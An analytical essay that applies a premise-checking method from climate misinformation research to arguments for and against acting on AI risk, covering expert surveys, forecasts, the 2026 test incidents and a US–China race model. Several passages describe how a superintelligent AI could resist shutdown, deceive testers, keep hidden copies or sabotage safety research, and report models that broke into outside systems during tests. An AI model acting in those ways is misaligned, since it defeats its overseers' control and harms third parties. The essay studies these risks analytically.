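People rarely state an argument in full. The logic check is a way of filling in what they leave out and finding where the reasoning fails. Cook and colleagues devised it for climate claims, and Flack and colleagues extended it to most of the CARDS list. It has seven steps:

1. Pick the typical form of the argument. Flack and colleagues read up to 20 paragraphs for each claim and looked for one argument that represented them all, or at least the most common one.
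2. Write out the premises and the conclusion as statements that can be true or false.
3. Decide how strong the conclusion is meant to be. "Humans are not causing this warming" needs premises that guarantee it, while "humans may not be the main cause" only needs premises that make it more likely.
4. Check whether the conclusion follows. One way is to put a different subject into the same argument and see whether the result is absurd.
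5. If it does not follow, add the hidden premise that would make it follow.
6. Check that no word changes its meaning along the way.
7. Test every premise, hidden ones included, for truth and for known fallacies such as cherry picking.

Cook and colleagues examine the claim that the climate changed naturally in the past, so the current change is natural. They show that the conclusion does not follow by pointing out that people may be to blame for a swan's death even if an earlier swan died without human involvement. The argument needs the added premise that whatever did not cause something in the past is not causing it now, which is plainly false. If the conclusion is weakened to "the current change may be natural", it does follow, but it no longer rules out a human cause.

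The method needs one change for arguments about AI risk, because nearly all of them, on both sides, are provisional. Cook and colleagues hold that an argument with a provisional conclusion cannot refute human-caused warming, and they leave open how to weigh two provisional arguments against each other. The analyst should therefore write "probably" into the conclusion wherever the speaker means it, and ask how much the premises raise the probability that the claim is true.

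### What the 91% figure measures

Flack and colleagues checked 46 climate claims and found fallacies in all of them. In 42, at least one fallacy was in a hidden premise. The other four needed no hidden premise. *New Publication*, BaerbelW and Cook's (2026) summary of the study, concludes that almost all misinformation is meant to hide how it misleads. But everyone leaves premises unstated, even when they aren't trying to mislead.

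The selection of claims explains part of the result. Flack and colleagues took their paragraphs from the think tanks and blogs that CARDS draws on, so the figure does not describe objections to climate policy in general. The team replaced paragraphs that contained merely probable arguments. They also dropped claims with too few examples, including one about carbon capture that some mainstream experts share. But dropping claims cannot explain much of the result. The team reports leaving out five, and even if none of them had a fallacious hidden premise, the share would still be 42 out of 51, or 82%.

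The method probably explains more. Each of the 42 arguments that needed a hidden premise had a fallacious one. If an analyst insists that the conclusion must follow with certainty, the missing premise usually has to be sweeping, and sweeping statements are usually false. The Conversation's *How to use critical thinking to spot false climate claims* acknowledges that adding hidden premises "often produces such glaringly false claims". The same problem affects everyday reasoning such as "The sky is black, so it's going to rain", which is valid only if black skies always bring rain. That premise is a hasty generalization, but taking an umbrella is still sensible.

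Analysts can also choose between hidden premises. One of the 46 claims is that a single climate policy would have a negligible impact, so we should not have it. Flack and colleagues supply the premise that a policy is not worth having unless it solves the problem. A critic could instead mean that the policy's small benefit does not justify its cost, which is not a fallacy and may be true of some policies. Flack and colleagues did not check arguments for climate action in the same way, so their study does not show whether those would do much better. Anyone who checks objections to acting on AI risk should supply the most plausible premise that makes each argument work, and should check the arguments for acting too.

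### A worked example: people will have many chances to intervene

Swoboda and colleagues, most of them philosophers in Belgium, reconstruct three popular arguments against focusing on existential risk, which they take to mean mainly human extinction. They do not attribute the full versions to any particular critic. They are not all neutral, since one of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development.

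One of the arguments is that people will have many chances to stop a superintelligence before it can destroy them. It draws on several critics. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that the way to deal with a doomsday computer is "don't build one". Blake Richards and colleagues argued that a superintelligence would depend on people for energy and computer chips until the economy was fully automated, which is a long way off. Schmidt's remark about turning the computers off belongs here too. In slightly shortened form, the reconstruction is:

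- Premise 1: A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after several checkpoints.
- Premise 2: The checkpoints include building it, giving up control of the resources it needs, fully automating the economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction, and being able to shut it down.
- Premise 3: At any checkpoint that people encounter, they have an opportunity to prevent or reduce the danger.
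- Conclusion: People can prevent the danger by making the right decisions at these points.

Many people who worry about AI risk would accept this conclusion. The pause the Future of Life Institute wanted would have been a decision at the first checkpoint. To turn the argument into an objection to acting now, a speaker has to conclude that people probably will prevent the danger without any special effort today. That changes the meaning of "can" from "it is possible" to "we can count on it", the kind of slip that step 6 is meant to catch.

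This stronger conclusion needs at least two hidden premises:

- People will recognize a dangerous system before it is too late.
- Everyone who could build such a system will agree not to, or others will stop them.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt both. AI models have developed abilities that nobody predicted, and tools for explaining how models work can produce plausible but misleading explanations. As for cooperation, no leading lab joined the 2023 pause, but the danger was still hypothetical then, and labs might respond differently to a clear one. The company heads who called for a coordinated slowdown in September 2026 were more willing in principle, though achieving coordination is much harder than calling for it.

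For the checkpoints after a superintelligence exists, Swoboda and colleagues rely on the definition of superintelligence. Such an AI would greatly outperform people at almost everything, including planning and persuasion, so it could make money on financial markets, hack into weapons facilities, and keep backup copies of itself in many places. This reply is weaker than they suggest, because money and persuasion work by getting people to do things. Richards and colleagues could answer that the AI would still need people to keep the power on. But it could need people's help without being under their control, because the people helping may not know whom they are working for.

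The objection is most convincing as a claim about probability. Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, argues in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes that doomsday scenarios depend on a long chain of conditions, any of which could fail. If each of the five checkpoints independently had an even chance of stopping the danger, the probability of the danger getting past all five would be 0.5⁵, or about 3%. But one cause, such as an AI that deceives its testers or a race between companies, could defeat several checkpoints at once. If a single cause decided all five, the probability would be 50%. The strength of the objection therefore depends heavily on whether the checkpoints are likely to fail together, which the slogan "just turn it off" doesn't address.

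### Distraction and human frailty

The distraction argument starts from the premise that talking about existential risk increases hype and investment, helps technology executives dominate the policy debate while they push for self-regulation, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that does not exist yet. The next premise is that these effects distract from harms that AI causes today, such as bias and loss of privacy.

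Swoboda and colleagues point out that this argument treats attention as fixed, so that more concern about one danger means less about another. They accept there may be some trade-offs but find little evidence of serious distraction. Even if the argument is sound, it is about the effects of warnings, and the danger could still be real.

The argument from human frailty is that AI can threaten humanity's existence only through human failings, such as carelessness, selfishness or poor regulation. We already have good reasons to reduce those failings, the argument goes, so we don't need to spend much on studying AI takeover. Swoboda and colleagues reply that researchers may have to study takeover to find out which failings matter most.

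They also think the argument risks becoming empty. If every failure to foresee how separate discoveries might combine counts as a human failing, then so does the cause of every technological accident, and "reduce human failings" is no longer useful advice. A more modest version is still plausible, which is that money is limited and some might do more good if governments spent it on policing careless companies. Making that case requires comparing the costs and benefits.

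### The same check on an argument for AI risk

Swoboda and colleagues also summarize a common argument that AI could escape human control, without putting it through the same test. It goes roughly like this:

- Premise 1: It is difficult to specify exactly what we want an AI to do.
- Premise 2: Whatever its final goal, an AI is likely to adopt certain subgoals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources.
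- Premise 3: An AI that can improve itself may quickly become far more intelligent than people.
- Premise 4: An AI with the wrong goal is likely to resist when people try to correct it or shut it down.
- Premise 5: A superintelligent AI could defeat those attempts.
- Conclusion: People will lose control of AI, with catastrophic results.

The premises contain only "likely" and "may", so they do not support "will" in the conclusion. Even a more cautious conclusion needs hidden premises, such as that a badly specified goal will be disastrous and not just a nuisance. The usual illustration is King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then could not eat. Assuming from one legend that most badly specified goals are that dangerous would be a hasty generalization.

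Another hidden premise of the argument for AI risk is that an AI will pursue its goal so single-mindedly that it adopts any subgoal that would help. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy record a contrary argument, from an interview with Shah, that AI systems will be optimizers only "in the same way that humans are optimizers". People often fail to do things that would help them reach their goals. The argument for AI risk also assumes that nobody will notice the problem and fix it while they still can. The checkpoint objection assumes that somebody will, and both assumptions need support.

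This argument would also fail by the standard that Flack and colleagues applied to climate claims. Failing that standard does not make its conclusion false, or those of the objections. Suppose someone gives each of the three hidden premises a 50% chance of being true, given the ones before it. The argument then supports a probability of catastrophe of at most 0.5³, or about 13%, which is far from certain but very high for a danger of this size. The total risk could be higher, because people could also cause a catastrophe by using AI to make biological weapons, which does not require an AI with goals of its own.

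## Placing objections that doubt the danger

Many people oppose acting on AI risk because they think there is little danger. Four of the five top-level categories in CARDS cover this kind of opposition to climate action, and three of those four have a counterpart in the dispute over AI.

| Climate claim | Counterpart for AI | What would count against the AI objection |
|---|---|---|
| Global warming is not happening | AI that could cause a catastrophe is far off | AI doing things that the speaker expected to take decades |
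| Humans are not causing it | None | – |
| Its effects are not bad | Powerful AI will be controllable or benign | AI breaking limits that its developers tried to impose |
| Climate science and the climate movement are unreliable | The people who worry are biased or selling something | Equal worry among people with nothing to gain from it |

The climate objection "humans are not causing it" has no clean counterpart for AI because everybody agrees that people build AI. The climate version is a reason not to act, since cutting emissions would be pointless if the sun were warming the planet. Blaming people for AI disasters, however, gives governments somebody to regulate. The nearest equivalent arises when an AI model misbehaves in a test and a sceptic answers that the testers provoked it. That is a fair question about cause, but it bears on whether people can control AI, so coders can put it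 in the category about control.

### "Such AI is far off"

A sceptic can accept that AI is useful and improving but still think that passing tests is much easier than working unaided for months in the real world. Forecasts of human-level AI also have a poor record. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any human job within 20 years. Safety researchers may also be studying the wrong machines if the dangerous systems are decades away and work differently from today's.

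AI researchers' forecasts give this view some support, though the answers depend heavily on the wording. In October 2023 Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked 2,778 researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was a 50% chance by 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that it had been 2060 a year earlier. But when Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, the date was 2116. The two milestones are nearly the same, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no firm forecast.

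More recent forecasts do not give much earlier dates. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting contests, when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports that the median expert expected this in 2050, assuming it happens this century, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2047. The view that such AI is 20 years away is therefore consistent with expert opinion.

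But these forecasters have recently been too cautious. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Leaders of AI companies were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. That record is some reason to take seriously the forecasts of people inside the companies, who expect much faster progress than outsiders do. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found that 91% of staff at the AI company Anthropic expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults.

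Mathematics has produced the clearest surprise. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely AI was to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a list of famous unsolved questions, by 2040. A quarter of them put the chance at 30% or less. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI, Claude. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026) certified the proof as correct. Nobody can now defend the claim that AI only repeats what people have already written. A sceptic can still say that mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check every step, which it can't do for running a company or seizing a power grid.

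### "It will be controllable or benign"

The fullest case for this view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They use "normal" to mean that AI will change society over decades and that people can stay in charge of it. A normal technology can still be important in their view, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

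Their argument starts by separating the invention of AI methods from the development and adoption of products. Labs can release a better model every few months, but hospitals and banks change slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric power because their owners had to redesign buildings and jobs around it.

Narayanan and Kapoor then argue that intelligence matters less than power, meaning the ability to change the world. They say that people have always gained power through tools and that AI is one more tool. They doubt that AI will do much better than teams of trained people with simple software, even at forecasting world events or persuading people to act against their own interests.

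As for control, Narayanan and Kapoor think companies have good reason not to give an AI an important job before it has proved reliable at lesser ones. An AI that badly misread its goals would fail at the lesser jobs first. Engineers can also limit an AI's permissions, monitor it, and install automatic cut-offs, none of which depends on the AI having good intentions. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that accidents and misuse are real dangers and want society to become more resilient to them. They oppose confining powerful AI to a few developers, because that concentrates power and makes any single failure matter more.

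Some evidence from 2026 supports the point about slow adoption. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, September 2026). The prediction about forecasting is closer to being refuted. In spring 2025, ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots by 20 points per question on the forecasting site Metaculus. By summer 2026, their lead was 0.26 points, a statistical tie, according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026). The bots have not overtaken the professionals in this comparison, so the prediction still holds for now.

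A more serious problem is that slow adoption offers little protection against a danger that begins inside an AI company. A developer can use a new model for AI research as soon as it is ready, without waiting for customers to adopt it. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote that those companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". They asked the American government to support work on tools for deliberately slowing that process, but did not ask for a slowdown now. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that research has bottlenecks too, such as scarce computing power and experiments that take time. How much those bottlenecks would slow an automated lab is one of the main points on which they disagree with people who expect a sudden loss of control.

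Narayanan and Kapoor are closer on policy to people who want action on AI risk than the title of their essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, suggests. They wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) with several of the people behind AI 2027, a scenario in which AI develops extremely fast. Both sides agreed that nobody has solved how to align AI with human intentions, and that transparency and auditing are worthwhile. A coder who classified Narayanan and Kapoor as opposed to acting on AI risk would be wrong about most of the measures that "acting on AI risk" covers.

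Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope make a more technical case in *AI is Easy to Control* (2023). They argue that developers have more control over a model than an employer has over an employee, because they can alter every number inside it, reward the behaviour they want, and run it through simulated situations as often as they like. They also argue that AI picks up ordinary moral ideas by learning from human writing. But developers who can change every number may still not know which ones to change, and simulations are informative only if the model behaves the same way in reality.

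### What the incidents of 2026 showed

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

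*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (CNN, August 2026) and *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (The Indian Express, September 2026) describe cases similar to Anthropic's. Martin writes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that such incidents and new warnings from researchers moved a once-abstract risk to the centre of public debate.

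Someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly call these incidents ordinary engineering failures. Somebody set up a network badly, and better isolation would have kept the models away from real targets. None of them shows an AI with a secret plan, but they weaken the argument that companies will test AI carefully before they trust it, because the failures happened during the tests.

The best outside assessment partly supports the sceptics. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, examined the claim in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's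 report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

A sceptic can therefore cite METR to argue that the models of July 2026 were unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but not that developers know how to control AI. If the models' limited ability is the main protection, that protection weakens as they improve. In November, *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, 2026) reported that both companies had far more powerful models internally, which had been hard to contain or control in tests. In September, Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, already saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

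### "The people who worry are biased"

People who join the AI safety community because they are already worried then find jobs and friends in it, and outsiders treat them as the experts. Skill at building AI also may not make someone good at forecasting its effects. One can make this objection without accusing anyone of lying, and it is separate from the charge that AI companies exaggerate the danger for profit.

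Self-selection can distort survey estimates of AI risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event on the subject. Before the event, the audience's median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power was about 50%. The median among AI researchers who answered a nearly identical question in 2023 was 5%.

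Surveys can reduce this problem by choosing people for their publications rather than their interest in safety. Grace and colleagues did that in 2023, and 1,321 of their respondents answered the version of the question with the 5% median. The mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high figures. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the team's 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, reports that over half of them gave extinction or severe disempowerment at least a 10% chance, and that 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority. If the wording was the same, the median at least doubled in a year.

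In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, who had declined to take part, objected that many of the survey questions reflected the outlook of people already worried about existential risk. Only about 15% of the researchers contacted in 2023 responded. Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates, but we still don't know how worried the people who didn't respond were, so the true figures could be considerably lower. Even so, as Alexander points out, the respondents were mostly academics with no company affiliation, so the worry is not confined to AI companies and safety organizations.

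The surveys are also getting old. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) describes a University College London survey of 4,260 researchers, run in summer 2024, before companies released models that reason at length before answering. Alexander expects that researchers would give higher figures today. That is plausible after the events of 2026, but nobody has published a comparable survey to confirm it.

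### How far apart the experts are

Individual estimates vary widely around these averages. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from prominent figures, including 99.9% from Roman Yampolskiy and less than 0.01% from Yann LeCun. LeCun shared the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on the methods behind modern AI, but Hinton's estimate is 10–20% and Bengio's is 20%. Some of these people are estimating the chance of extinction, while others include a permanent loss of power, and they do not all have the same period in mind. These differences explain some of the spread, but not the more than thousandfold gap between LeCun's estimate and Bengio's.

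Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts about their views and their knowledge of AI safety. The experts fell into two camps, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the term for AIs with different goals adopting the same subgoals. The experts who knew least about such ideas were the least worried.

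Field suggests that better explanations of AI safety could narrow the gap. But the causation could run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Experts may also skip the literature on instrumental convergence because they already think the idea is baseless. To find out, researchers would have to teach the ideas to randomly chosen experts and see whether their estimates change.

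Experts who disagree about the danger can still partly agree on what to do. In Field's survey, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* (2026) found that foreign-policy experts agreed on almost nothing except that governments are unprepared.

### Eight weeks of argument

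The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether long discussion would bring the two sides closer to agreement, and described the result in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). In April and May 2023 it recruited 11 experts in relevant fields who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks the participants read background material, debated, and looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds.

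At the end, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Neither group had moved far towards the other. One of the most useful questions they found was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants' forecasts implied that even the answer to this question would close the gap by only about one percentage point.

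The two groups disagreed much less about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being in that time. Part of the dispute is therefore about how soon AI could cause such harm.

With starting points this far apart, a person's estimate is a poor sign of whether they are open to evidence. Suppose both groups see evidence that is ten times likelier if a catastrophe is coming than if it is not. Each should multiply its odds by ten:

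- Worried group: 20% is odds of 1 to 4, which become 10 to 4, or about 71%.
- Sceptics: 0.12% is odds of about 1 to 832, which become 10 to 832, or about 1.2%.

Both have responded correctly to the same evidence, yet the gap between them has grown from about 20 percentage points to 70. To move from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need evidence 208 times more likely if a catastrophe were coming than if it were not. A sceptic could therefore take the 2026 incidents into account and still give a low figure. Asking whether the figure had gone up would reveal more than asking whether it was low.

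A low figure doesn't settle the policy question either. If the catastrophe killed everyone now alive, a 0.12% chance of it would mean about 10 million expected deaths. That is a good reason to take cheap precautions, but not to take every precaution regardless of cost.

### Why "denial" rarely fits

Climate scientists agree far more closely on the cause of global warming. *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature* (Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues, 2013) examined the abstracts of 11,944 papers. About two-thirds took no position on the cause, but of those that took one, 97% agreed that people are warming the planet. *Consensus revisited* (Myers, Doran and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 2,780 earth scientists. Of these, 91% agreed, as did all the climate experts who had published most on the subject.

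Expertise in AI safety is harder to separate from prior worry than expertise in climate science is, so Field's finding that knowledgeable experts worry more may not fit the same pattern. A student can become a climatologist through an interest in oceans or clouds, but few people learn about instrumental convergence except by reading about AI risk.

The climate studies also addressed an easier question, the cause of warming that had already been recorded. Climate scientists disagree more about forecasts. In 2024 the Guardian asked 380 scientists who had worked on UN climate reports how far temperatures would rise this century. Almost half expected at least 3°C, while 6% thought the world would stay within the agreed limit of 1.5°C. Their answers depended on what governments will do as well as on physics, and forecasts of AI catastrophe also depend on what governments will do.

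The label "denial" doesn't fit someone who thinks that an AI catastrophe is unlikely, because the typical researcher in the 2023 survey thought so too. It comes closer to fitting some narrower claims, including one that worried people make:

| Claim that the evidence contradicts | Nearby claim that is still defensible |
|---|---|
| AI cannot discover anything new. | AI is weaker at work that nobody can check quickly. |
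| AI models stay within the limits of a test. | Better isolation would have prevented the known incidents. |
| Developers have shown that their models are safely aligned. | The models METR considered were probably not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. |
| Serious AI researchers do not worry about extinction. | Many AI researchers think extinction is unlikely. |
| Experts agree that AI will probably wipe us out. | Many AI researchers put the chance at 10% or more. |

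A claim in the left column may still be an honest mistake, since much of the evidence against it is only a few months old. Coders should therefore label the claim as contradicted without judging the speaker's motives. Someone who sees the evidence and moves to the claim on the right has responded to that evidence, and may still have a good objection.

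## Placing objections that accept the danger but oppose action

Many people who accept that AI could cause a catastrophe still oppose a pause, a licence or an audit. Most of their arguments resemble one of Lamb and colleagues' twelve arguments for climate delay, though even a close resemblance does not make an argument wrong. The fit is close where the AI and climate arguments use the same reasoning, partial where an important step differs, and forced where the climate label would mislead.

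| Delay argument | Counterpart for AI | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Individualism | Punish people who misuse AI and leave developers alone. | Partial |
| Whataboutism | Other harms, or other developers, are worse. | Partial |
| The "free rider" excuse | China will not stop. | Close |
| Technological optimism | AI will solve the alignment problem. | Close |
| Fossil fuel solutionism | Only the leading labs can make AI safe. | Partial |
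| All talk, little action | We already lead the world in AI safety. | Close |
| No sticks, just carrots | Incentives and voluntary standards are enough. | Close |
| Appeal to social justice | Rules hurt start-ups, open models and poorer countries. | Partial |
| Appeal to well-being | Slowing AI costs lives. | Partial |
| Policy perfectionism | It is too early, and we need more evidence. | Partial |
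| Change is impossible | Nobody can stop the technology. | Close |
| Doomism | It is already too late. | Forced |

### Users, other harms and other companies

The oil company BP ran a campaign that encouraged people to calculate their carbon footprints. Lamb and colleagues cite the campaign as an example of individualism because it moved attention from the companies that sell oil to the people who burn it. In AI policy, the same move shifts attention from developers to users. In 2024 the computer scientist Andrew Ng argued against SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have made developers of the largest models guard against catastrophes. He compared AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and wanted governments to regulate the applications instead. The venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, also wants lawmakers to focus on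 how people use AI.

Ng is right that a developer can't foresee every use of a general-purpose model, and that fraud is illegal whether or not the fraudster used a chatbot. But such laws mostly work by punishing someone afterwards, which does little good after a catastrophe, and an AI that escapes human control has no user to punish. The models that broke into outside systems in 2026 did so during their developers' own tests. "Regulate the use" is a reasonable answer to scams, but it becomes delay when someone offers it as the answer to loss of control.

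Vice President JD Vance has put responsibility on the companies instead. In September 2026 he told AI companies not to build "Frankenstein" and then ask for regulation, according to Times of Oman's *Don't build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation* (2026). The companies could stop, but one that stops alone loses customers to its competitors, which is a good reason to ask for a rule that binds them all.

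One of the two AI versions of whataboutism is the claim that other harms matter more. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, quotes a speech Kamala Harris gave as vice president in London on 1 November 2023, during Britain's AI Safety Summit. Harris said there were "additional threats that also demand our action", such as faulty and discriminatory AI systems. She had just said that existential threats demanded global action too, so this was not a delay argument. It would have been one if she had insisted that governments deal with today's harms first. Some measures, such as incident reporting, help with both kinds of harm.

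The other version is that someone else is worse. Lamb and colleagues quote a board member of a car manufacturer who wanted agriculture included in a carbon price first, and an Irish farmers' association that pointed to cars. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it might relax its own safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Its conditions included announcing the change and remaining more protective than the other developer. Without such conditions, a policy like this would let the most careless company set the standard for everyone.

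### The race with China

David Sacks made the China argument on 8 June 2026, when he said that America was only six to nine months ahead of China and that overregulation could make it lose that lead, according to Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*. Trump made the argument more simply in September, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins."

A small model shows when the argument works. Suppose each country can either slow down or race, and an AI catastrophe would cost each of them 100. The chance of a catastrophe is 20% if both race, 15% if only one does, and 5% if both slow down. A country that races alone also gains a lead, which is worth 20 to it and costs its rival 20. The numbers are invented. In each cell, America's result comes first and China's second:

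| | China slows down | China races |
|---|---|---|
| America slows down | −5, −5 | −35, +5 |
| America races | +5, −35 | −20, −20 |

If China races, America gets −20 by racing too and −35 by slowing down. If China slows down, America gets +5 by racing and −5 by slowing down. Racing is better for America either way, and the same goes for China. So both race and get −20, although both would have got −5 by slowing down. This is a prisoner's dilemma. An American who says "we can't slow down because China won't" is reasoning correctly here, and so is a Chinese official who says it about America.

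But the result depends on how much a lead is worth compared with the danger. If it is worth 7 instead of 20, the table becomes:

| | China slows down | China races |
|---|---|---|
| America slows down | −5, −5 | −22, −8 |
| America races | −8, −22 | −20, −20 |

Now America should race only if China does. If China slows down, racing gets America −8 and slowing down gets it −5, because the extra 10 points of risk outweigh the lead. Each country would prefer to slow down if it could trust the other to do the same. If a lead were worth less than 5, slowing down would be better whatever China did. People who disagree about the race may therefore disagree about how dangerous AI is or how bad it would be to come second.

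Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, worries about both. In a September 2026 essay, he warned that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger" but also wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*). He also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the machines that make them (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). A Chinese official could reasonably wonder whether the plan was to slow everybody down or only China.

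#### What Chinese policy shows so far

Chinese officials have not offered to slow down. The foreign ministry called the American debate "fear-mongering", and *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reports that both leaders had rejected the idea before their September summit. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that they still agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue in November. The official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) commit the two sides only to "exchange views on risks and benefits".

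But China does regulate AI. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) checks seven governments against 15 rules that would produce evidence about AI risks. As of February 2025, China fully met three: registering models, labelling AI-generated content and protecting whistleblowers. The United States fully met one, by having a government AI institute. China's rules mostly aim to control what people see online, so they are weak evidence of Beijing's views on catastrophe. But Castillo and Chan report that the head of China's Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system for managing AI security risks.

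These facts show that China will accept some rules, but not that it would slow down. Better evidence against the objection would be a Chinese proposal for a limit that foreigners could check, or a Chinese decision to hold back a valuable model because it was unsafe. The objection would be much stronger if Beijing refused inspections that Washington had offered to accept too, or if Chinese companies sped up during an American pause.

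#### Whether anyone could check an agreement

Arms control has both failed and succeeded. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which had no inspections, and ran a huge secret weapons programme anyway. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let the United States and the Soviet Union inspect each other's bases, and the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles.

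Some features of AI would help inspectors. Training the largest models takes enormous data centres, which are hard to hide, and advanced chips, which few companies can make. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before a Senate committee, called access to chips and the tools to make them the "most significant, controllable factor" in whether China catches up. If America can control chips well enough to keep them from a rival, governments can probably count them well enough to monitor a treaty. But in his essay Amodei also called for a crackdown on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China, which suggests that the existing controls can be evaded. Inspectors who can count chips may also be unable to tell what the chips are computing, and better algorithms could let a country that is cheating do more with fewer chips.

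Imperfect verification can still be useful. A country that cheats gains a lead only until its rival notices and starts racing again. If inspectors would notice within a month, the lead might be worth 7 instead of 20, which turns the first table into the second. The objection is sound if cheating could go unnoticed long enough to give one side a decisive advantage, but not if Beijing would accept inspectors and they would catch cheating early.

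Sacks's own estimate also weakens the case against a short American slowdown. A country that is six months ahead can give up two months and still lead, though it can't do that many times. According to Castillo and Chan, Chinese models are already as capable as American ones by some measures, in which case the United States has less of a lead to give up.

Competition between American companies has the same structure. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) quotes Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen of Axios, who wrote that AI builders "don't trust themselves, or each other" in an unregulated race. But the American government can impose the same rule on all of these companies, so the free-rider problem between them is an argument for regulation.

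Lamb and colleagues object to free-rider arguments that set unrealistic conditions for acting. By that standard, the China argument counts as delay when a speaker says that China will never cooperate and also opposes any attempt to find out whether it would. Vance did not go that far. According to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026), he told reporters that America had to "stay ahead of the curve", but also that "we want to make sure that we regulate smartly".

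### Better technology, careful companies and promises

In July 2023 OpenAI set out to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", an AI that would work out how to keep more powerful AI under control. It gave itself four years and promised the project a fifth of the computing power it had already secured. The company disbanded the team after less than a year. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned and complained that the company had put products ahead of safety.

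Automating safety research is a more plausible idea now than it was in 2023, because AI has become much better at research. It is also similar to Matt Hancock's hope for electric planes, but relying on it is riskier. People will know if electric planes don't arrive, but they may not find out that an AI's safety research contains subtle mistakes, or mistakes the AI put there on purpose, until they have relied on it. Citing automated safety research as a reason to go without precautions until it exists is a form of delay, though working on it is not.

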